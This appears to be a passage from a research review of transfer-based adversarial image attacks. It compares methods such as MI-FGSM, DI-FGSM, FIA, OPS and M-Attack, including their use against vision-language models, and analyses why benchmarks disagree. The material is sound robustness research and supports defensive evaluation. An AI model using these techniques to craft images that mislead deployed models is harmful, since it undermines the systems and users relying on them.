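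Their proof uses two networks that give the same output for every input but have different internal features. The first computes $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector and $w$ a list of weights. The second has features $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, so the two changes cancel. Any altered image therefore has the same effect on both outputs. But adding $\delta$ directly to the features changes the first output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot Q\delta$, which usually differ.

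Suppose the first network has two features with weights (1, 0), and the second has the same features rotated, so its weights are (0, 1). Adding (−1, 0) directly to each network's features lowers the first network's output by 1 but leaves the second's unchanged. If the attacker instead finds an image that moves the first network's features by (−1, 0), the second network computes its own features from that image. Those features move by (0, −1), so its output also falls by 1.

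If $Q$ is a random rotation, the direct change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. With 512 features, the average magnitude of the effect on the second network is about 3.5% of that on the first.

Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. Pixel perturbations worked nearly as well on other networks as on the surrogates, while perturbations added at an internal layer transferred far less. Of these, the ones added at the first layer transferred best, perhaps because the networks' features had not yet diverged much. The group acknowledges that real networks differ by more than a rotation, but the results are consistent with the proof.

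By this distinction, FIA, M-Attack and IAU-FOA are all attacks on the input. The distinction is harder to apply to vision-language models, because the group treats text as the true input and images as closer to a direct change to the language model's internal values. As evidence, they found that the adapters that pass image features to the language model produce very different representations in different models. M-Attack and its successors often transfer, although this finding would suggest that image attacks rarely do.

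The two results may differ because the attacks optimise for different things. Gupta and colleagues set out to explain failures of images optimised to make an entire vision-language model produce particular text, so the perturbation could depend on that model's adapter. An embedding-matching attack doesn't use an adapter. It alters the image so that several encoders embed it close to the target. If the unseen model's encoder does the same, its adapter passes on the wrong content as it would for a real picture of the target.

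The perturbations may also contain a faint picture of the target. Zhao, Pang and colleagues saw no trace of the target in theirs, which transferred weakly to most models. M-Attack's perturbations show recognisable shapes and details when magnified. According to Zhao, Li and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 detected suspicious artefacts in some M-Attack-V2 images, but its final answers still described the target.

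## What the attacks share, and how they compare under equal conditions

Most attacks on classifiers repeatedly compute a gradient on the surrogate, turn it into a direction, take a small step and clip the result. They differ in only a few parts of this loop, so a single formula describes nearly all of them. When two attacks differ in several parts, comparing their success rates can't show which part caused the difference.

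### One formula with three replaceable parts

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, described iterative attacks as variations on one update, in which each designer replaces a single component. With room for several input copies, the update is

$$g_{t+1}=R\Big(g_t,\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_{x_t}L\big(T_i(x_t)\big)\Big),\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

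Here $T_i$ is the transformation that produces the $i$-th input copy, $N$ is the number of copies and $L$ is the loss. The gradient rule $R$ combines the new average gradient with the previous result $g_t$. In I-FGSM, the image itself is the only copy, $L$ is the classification loss $J$, and $R$ returns the new gradient unchanged. MI-FGSM changes only $R$, which becomes $\mu g_t$ plus the normalised new gradient. Attacks that minimise their loss, such as FIA, use $-L$ in place of $L$.

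| Part | In I-FGSM | Attacks that replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient rule $R$ | Newest gradient only | Running total (MI-FGSM); look-ahead points (NI-FGSM, PI-FGSM, EMI-FGSM); neighbouring points (variance tuning, GRA); flat regions (RAP, PGN, MEF) |
| Input copies $T_i$ | The image itself | Resizing (DI-FGSM); shifts (TI-FGSM); scaling; mixing (Admix); altered frequencies (spectrum simulation); shuffled blocks; perspective changes; combinations (Learning to Transform, OPS); crops (M-Attack) |
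| Loss $L$ | Classification loss | Feature distance (TAP, Activation Attack); a guided feature change (ILA); weighted features (FIA, NAA, FMAA, RPA); weakened feature changes (ILPD); embedding similarity (M-Attack, IAU-FOA) |

The distinction between attacks that change the gradient update and attacks that transform the input is partly a matter of notation. NI-FGSM keeps MI-FGSM's running total of gradients but computes each new gradient at $T(x_t)=x_t+\alpha\mu g_t$, so it could equally count as an input transformation.

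A few attacks fit less well, such as P2FA, which changes the features directly and adds a second search outside the loop. But most designs specify only one of the three parts, so an attacker can combine a running total, random resizing and weighted features in one attack.

### Release dates and the story of succession

Momentum came first, when Dong and colleagues released MI-FGSM in October 2017. Xie and colleagues released DI-FGSM five months later, in March 2018. TAP and the first version of ILA, which both attack features, also date from 2018. The next table lists examples of work on each part of the formula.

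| Year | Gradient rule | Input copies | Loss on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | | Imitating another image's features |
| 2017 | MI-FGSM | Random distortions in a competition entry | |
| 2018 | | DI-FGSM | TAP, first ILA |
| 2019 | NI-FGSM | Gradient blurring, scaled copies | Activation Attack, second ILA |
| 2021 | Variance tuning | Admix | FIA |
| 2023 | PGN, GRA | Block shuffle and rotation | ILPD |
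| 2025 | Momentum-based adaptive matrix, Hessian penalty | Block stretch and shrink, OPS | P2FA, SMP-Attack |

The usual order is roughly right for the best-known attack of each kind, but it covers a period of only about a year. It also has exceptions, since Sabour and colleagues attacked features in 2015 and the runner-up in the 2017 competition already used random distortions. By conference date, which Zhao and colleagues use in their overview, TAP (2018) even precedes DI-FGSM (2019).

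Researchers published new attacks of all three kinds in 2021, 2023 and 2025, which suggests that the newer approaches did not replace the older ones. New feature attacks also often used MI-FGSM's update rule, and new input transformations nearly always did.

### How surveys and combined attacks shaped the history

Surveys sort attacks into families, which readers can easily mistake for historical periods. Zhao and colleagues assign each attack to one family based on the technique its inventors presented as their main contribution. FIA therefore counts as a feature attack, although it also uses momentum and randomly masked images.

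Other surveys group the attacks differently. Zhao and colleagues class variance tuning as an input augmentation, while the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues classes it as a gradient method. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) groups it with attacks that change the loss or the backward pass, and puts momentum and input transformations in one family. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts DI-FGSM under "semantic similarity". It also groups FIA with an attack that accumulates gradients averaged along a path of images, whereas Wang and colleagues class that attack as a gradient method.

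Combined attacks also made the history look like a sequence. Researchers usually add a new technique to the strongest existing combination, so the new paper reports the highest success rate and the older techniques are reduced to letters in an abbreviation. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs* (Zou, Pan and colleagues, 2021) has a table of twelve such abbreviations. One of them, RF-DE-TIM, stands for momentum, gradient blurring, resizing at several scales and steps of the full size $\epsilon$. The paper's best attack fooled six defences 93% of the time on average.

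Zou and colleagues also asked why random resizing and gradient blurring work well together. They noticed that randomly resizing an image leaves horizontal and vertical stripes of zeros in its gradient, and that blurring alters a striped picture much less than an ordinary one. They suggested that the stripes limit how much information is lost when the gradient is blurred. This explanation is intuitive but unproven. If it is right, how well blurring works depends on whether the attack also resizes images.

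The three-part history also leaves out attacks that change the surrogate. Some change how gradients flow back through the network, for example by favouring its skip connections, and others retrain the surrogate. DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate to bring its gradients closer to those of the data distribution, averaged 86.4% in the 2026 benchmark, second only to OPS among the untargeted attacks.

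Also missing from this history are trained generators, networks that learn to produce perturbations and then need only one forward pass per image. An early example, GAP, appeared at the same 2018 conference as MI-FGSM.

### Matching the number of input copies

Zhao and colleagues compared 23 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation limit of 16. They reduced each attack to its core technique and gave attacks in the same family the same settings. They also plotted success against the number of iterations and found that MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM levelled off within ten iterations and sometimes transferred worse after that, while the other iterative attacks needed more. The main comparison therefore used 10 iterations for these three and 50 for the others.

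The ranking of input transformations changed when each used the same number of input copies. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, variance tuning with 20 copies succeeded 68.62% of the time, compared with 65.38% for DI with one copy. When DI also used 20 copies, its success rate rose to 76.46%. DI and random shifts (TI) transferred best at every number of copies, and all five transformations improved with more copies.

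Zhao and colleagues concluded that DI, the oldest of the five, outperforms the later ones. Their comparison covers attacks up to 2021, which excludes block shuffling and perspective changes. They also tested techniques rather than complete attacks, so Admix's low score is for mixing without the additions in the original attack.

They explained the ranking by how much each transformation changes the surrogate's score for its top label. The change was 0.23 for DI, 0.0017 for TI, 0.00039 for scaling, 0.000091 for variance tuning's noise and −0.035 for Admix. This explanation fits the best and worst attacks but not the rest. TI transferred nearly as well as DI but changed the score less than a hundredth as much, and variance tuning did better than scaling in most of their tests despite changing the score less.

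The next table shows percentage success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Input transformations used five copies. The last column is the approximate root-mean-square change on the 0-to-255 scale at a limit of 16, calculated from the signal-to-noise ratios that Zhao and colleagues report.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 | ViT | ViT, limit of 8 | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
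| PGD | 79.6 | 43.6 | 21.2 | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| MI | 85.7 | 55.8 | 31.4 | 17.3 | 14.6 |
| PI | 92.1 | 66.0 | 33.3 | 19.0 | 12.8 |
| DI | 99.0 | 69.8 | 36.9 | 20.7 | 10.2 |
| Variance tuning | 95.4 | 67.1 | 35.9 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| Admix | 86.7 | 53.4 | 26.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
| Activation Attack | 61.8 | 43.5 | 26.1 | 13.1 | 11.9 |
| FIA | 97.5 | 88.4 | 61.8 | 26.2 | 12.0 |
| NAA | 96.7 | 85.0 | 55.0 | 28.4 | 11.9 |
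| CDA (trained generator) | 99.2 | 97.8 | 82.1 | 15.9 | 15.7 |

DI changes the image only slightly more than PGD does, so larger perturbations cannot explain its better transfer. FIA changes the image less than MI does but transfers much better, which counts against the suspicion that FIA succeeds mainly because fixed weights produce larger perturbations.

The comparison is fair within each family but less so between families, because the attacks computed different numbers of gradients. DI computed 250 per image, FIA about 80 (including those for its weights), and MI 10. FIA beat DI on Inception v3 and ViT with about a third of the computation.

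None of the attacks in the table greatly increased the error rate of an adversarially trained network. It misclassified 22.2% of unaltered images, 22.1% of PGD examples and 25.1% of FIA examples. Only an attack built on a surrogate with similar adversarial training clearly succeeded, causing 62.0% error. On Google Cloud Vision, PGD changed the top label of 55% of images, DI 65% and FIA 74%. Each attack was tested on only 100 images, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

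Li and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave every input transformation a single copy per step. They used each of ten networks in turn as the surrogate and tested the attacks on the others, with 100 iterations and a perturbation limit of 8. They measured the targets' remaining accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The best combination used PI-FGSM with random noise, resizing, shifts and dropped patches of the perturbation, and left an average accuracy of 42.42%. Replacing PI-FGSM with NI-FGSM gave 42.45%, and replacing it with MI-FGSM gave 42.46%. PI-FGSM had beaten MI-FGSM by nearly 16 points in its inventors' tests, but its advantage shrank to 0.04 points when the attack already included several input transformations.

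Adding more transformations usually strengthened Li and colleagues' attacks, but scaling and Admix weakened them. Scaling raised the targets' accuracy from 42.42% to 43.12%, and Admix raised it to 44.11%. Li and colleagues also found that shifting the image worked better than blurring the gradient, which is the method TI-FGSM uses.

### The 2026 benchmark and the cost of its leaders

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers more than a hundred attacks. For most untargeted ones, they used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 1,000 images, a perturbation limit of 16 and ten iterations, with MI-FGSM as the base for input transformations and feature attacks. They tested the attacks on eight ordinary networks, including the surrogate, and five defences. The published averages include success on the surrogate, which isn't transfer, so the table adds averages over the other twelve targets, calculated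 from the individual success rates.

| Attack | Published average, % | Average without the surrogate, % |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.7 | 21.7 |
| FGSM | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| FIA | 38.6 | 36.2 |
| DI-FGSM | 49.6 | 45.6 |
| Variance tuning | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| PGN | 70.6 | 68.2 |
| BFA, best feature attack | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| MEF, best gradient attack | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| OPS, best input transformation | 91.2 | 90.4 |

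Including the surrogate hides much of I-FGSM's weakness, because I-FGSM fools the surrogate 99.6% of the time and FGSM only 49.2%. FGSM's lead grows from under 3 points to 7 once the surrogate is left out. (FIA's published average also seems slightly too low, since the 13 rates listed for it average 41.0%.)

The corrected averages still include errors that no attack caused. The adversarially trained target misclassified 39.7% of I-FGSM examples, and its error was at least 38.4% under every attack in the untargeted tests. This model probably misclassifies more than a third of the images without any attack, which adds about three points to every average.

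Many newer attacks did worse than older ones. AI-FGTM, which uses the Adam optimiser, averaged 36.3%, below plain MI-FGSM. ATTA, LPM and MaskBlock, three input transformations that came after DI-FGSM, averaged between 39.7% and 41.8%, compared with 49.6% for DI-FGSM. A version of Zou and colleagues' method that resizes the image to several scales reached 68.1%, more than scaled copies (47.9%) or Admix (56.6%). This supports Zhao and colleagues' finding that resizing is hard to beat when it also uses several copies.

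The leading attacks are clearly stronger than the early ones, but they need far more computation. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation attacks use, though their own tables of success rates don't include it. In ten iterations, DI-FGSM normally needs 10 gradients per image, while MEF used about 200 or 400 in its inventors' tests and OPS would need about 1,010 with ten perturbations and ten operators per step. OPS leads DI-FGSM by 42 points, but at those settings it would need about 100 times as many gradients. There is no comparable figure for BFA.

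Computation probably doesn't account for the whole lead, because extra copies bring diminishing returns. For Learning to Transform, going from 20 copies to 50 added only 1.5 points. But the benchmark doesn't report how DI-FGSM performs with 100 copies. With one copy, DI-FGSM comes within about three points of variance tuning, which uses 21 times as many gradients. Zhao and colleagues found almost the same gap before they matched the number of copies.

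The ranking also depends on the attacker's goal. In targeted tests with 300 iterations, Learning to Transform averaged 56.6% and OPS 37.7%, although OPS was much better against the defences. BFA averaged only 4.3%, which suggests that a feature attack that is good at removing evidence for the correct label may not create evidence for a chosen one.

### Why the two studies disagree about FIA

Both studies tested attacks from ResNet-50 on a vision transformer with a limit of 16, but they reached opposite conclusions about FIA and DI. These are the success rates on ViT, in percent:

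| Attack | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PGD or I-FGSM | 21.2 | 7.5 |
| MI | 31.4 | 14.5 |
| DI | 36.9 | 27.5 |
| Variance tuning | 35.9 | 31.9 |
| ILA | 38.3 | 12.8 |
| NAA | 55.0 | 19.5 |
| FIA | 61.8 | 12.6 |

FIA leads DI by 25 points in the first study and trails it by 15 in the second. ILA and NAA also do much worse in the second study, so part of the reason for the reversal probably applies to feature attacks in general.

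The number of iterations may explain why the two studies differ. The first ran feature attacks for 50 iterations, while the second ran FIA and NAA for 10. Zhao and colleagues had found that such attacks need more than ten iterations to level off. NAA fooled the surrogate only 84.7% of the time in the 2026 benchmark, which suggests that it had not leveled off. But FIA fooled the surrogate 98.0% of the time, and ten iterations had been enough for good transfer in the original FIA experiments.

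The choice of layer may matter as much. Zhao and colleagues tested several layers of their surrogate, ResNet-50, and used the one that worked best, at the end of the second of its four main blocks. The last block did much worse. Wang and colleagues give such settings only in their published code, but one of their results suggests that their settings for FIA were unfavourable. RPA, which differs from FIA mainly in its masks, fooled ViT 35.9% of the time, almost three times as often as FIA. In the original RPA paper, the two attacks were only two to four points apart.

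Zhao and colleagues tested DI and FIA without momentum, while Wang and colleagues built both on MI-FGSM, which adds momentum and so favours DI. Momentum had greatly raised DI's success in the original experiments. FIA may gain less from it because its fixed weights already keep the update direction steady. This could narrow FIA's lead, but it doesn't explain why FIA did worse than MI-FGSM alone.

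Image selection is a weaker explanation. Zhao and colleagues kept only images that their convolutional networks classified correctly, and Wang and colleagues used the 1,000 images associated with the 2017 competition. A harder or easier set of images would raise or lower all the rates, but is unlikely by itself to reverse the order of two attacks.

MI ran for ten iterations in both studies, but its success still differed by 17 points on ViT and by 18 on Inception v3, so something besides the number of iterations must differ. It could be the step size, the images or the surrogate's weights. Wang and colleagues point out that newer public weights for ResNet come from training with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. If the two studies used different weights, their surrogates were different models with the same name. The reversal is therefore only partly explained, and separating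 the possible causes would require running FIA on one set of weights, at each layer, with 10 and 50 iterations, with and without momentum.

### Conventions inherited from 2017

After MI-FGSM, the competition images, a perturbation limit of 16 and ten iterations became standard settings. These shared settings make results from different papers look comparable even when other settings differ. For example, MI-FGSM's success rate from Inception v3 to Inception v4 was 48.8% in its own paper but 36.6% in the DI-FGSM paper, where DI-FGSM reached 35.5%. The two attacks were about equal in that experiment, but comparing DI-FGSM's result with the one in the MI-FGSM paper would make DI-FGSM look 13 points worse.

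A limit of 16 is large enough to hide differences between attacks. When Zhao and colleagues halved it to 8, DI's lead over FIA on DenseNet-121 grew from 1.5 points to 7.5, while FIA's lead over DI on ViT shrank from 25 points to 5.5. The success rate of the trained generator CDA on ViT fell from 82.1% to 15.9%, which put it behind DI.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, object that an untargeted attack at a limit of 16 may simply damage the picture enough to confuse many networks, without finding a weakness they share. They recommend a limit of 4 for untargeted attacks, and counting only images that every tested system classifies correctly before the attack. They also recommend targeted tests at a limit of 16, since general damage rarely produces the target label. Targeted tests at a limit of 4 are too strict to be useful, because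 nearly all attacks score close to zero.

Ten iterations is an arbitrary limit, and an attacker has little reason to stop there. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) argue in *SoK* that attacks should get equal running time instead. They ran targeted attacks on DenseNet-201 for 30 minutes per batch of images. At 100 iterations each, an attack called SMI-FGSM looked slightly better than the combination of momentum and diverse inputs. But the combination ran nearly twice as fast and did better when both had equal time. The combination's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran long enough.

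However, longer runs don't always help. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, one attack's success rate peaked at about ten iterations, although the surrogate's loss kept rising until the end. Suya and colleagues also found that attacks fooled the surrogate almost every time long before transfer stopped improving. An attacker without access to the target therefore can't reliably tell when to stop, and a benchmark that reports each attack's best iteration relies on information the attacker wouldn't have.

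Some common shortcuts make attacks look stronger than they would be in practice. Many papers test adversarial images without the resizing and cropping that usually come before the target model. When Li and colleagues restored these steps, the targets' average accuracy on I-FGSM examples from ResNet-50 rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. Wang and colleagues note that some studies test images with fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file cannot store. They recommend saving the images before testing them.

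The habit of using only undefended surrogates has the opposite effect. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) models attack and defence as a game and compares an attacker limited to undefended surrogates with one who may also choose a defended surrogate. Allowing the defended surrogate increased the expected loss of accuracy 3.73 times on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times on ImageNet.
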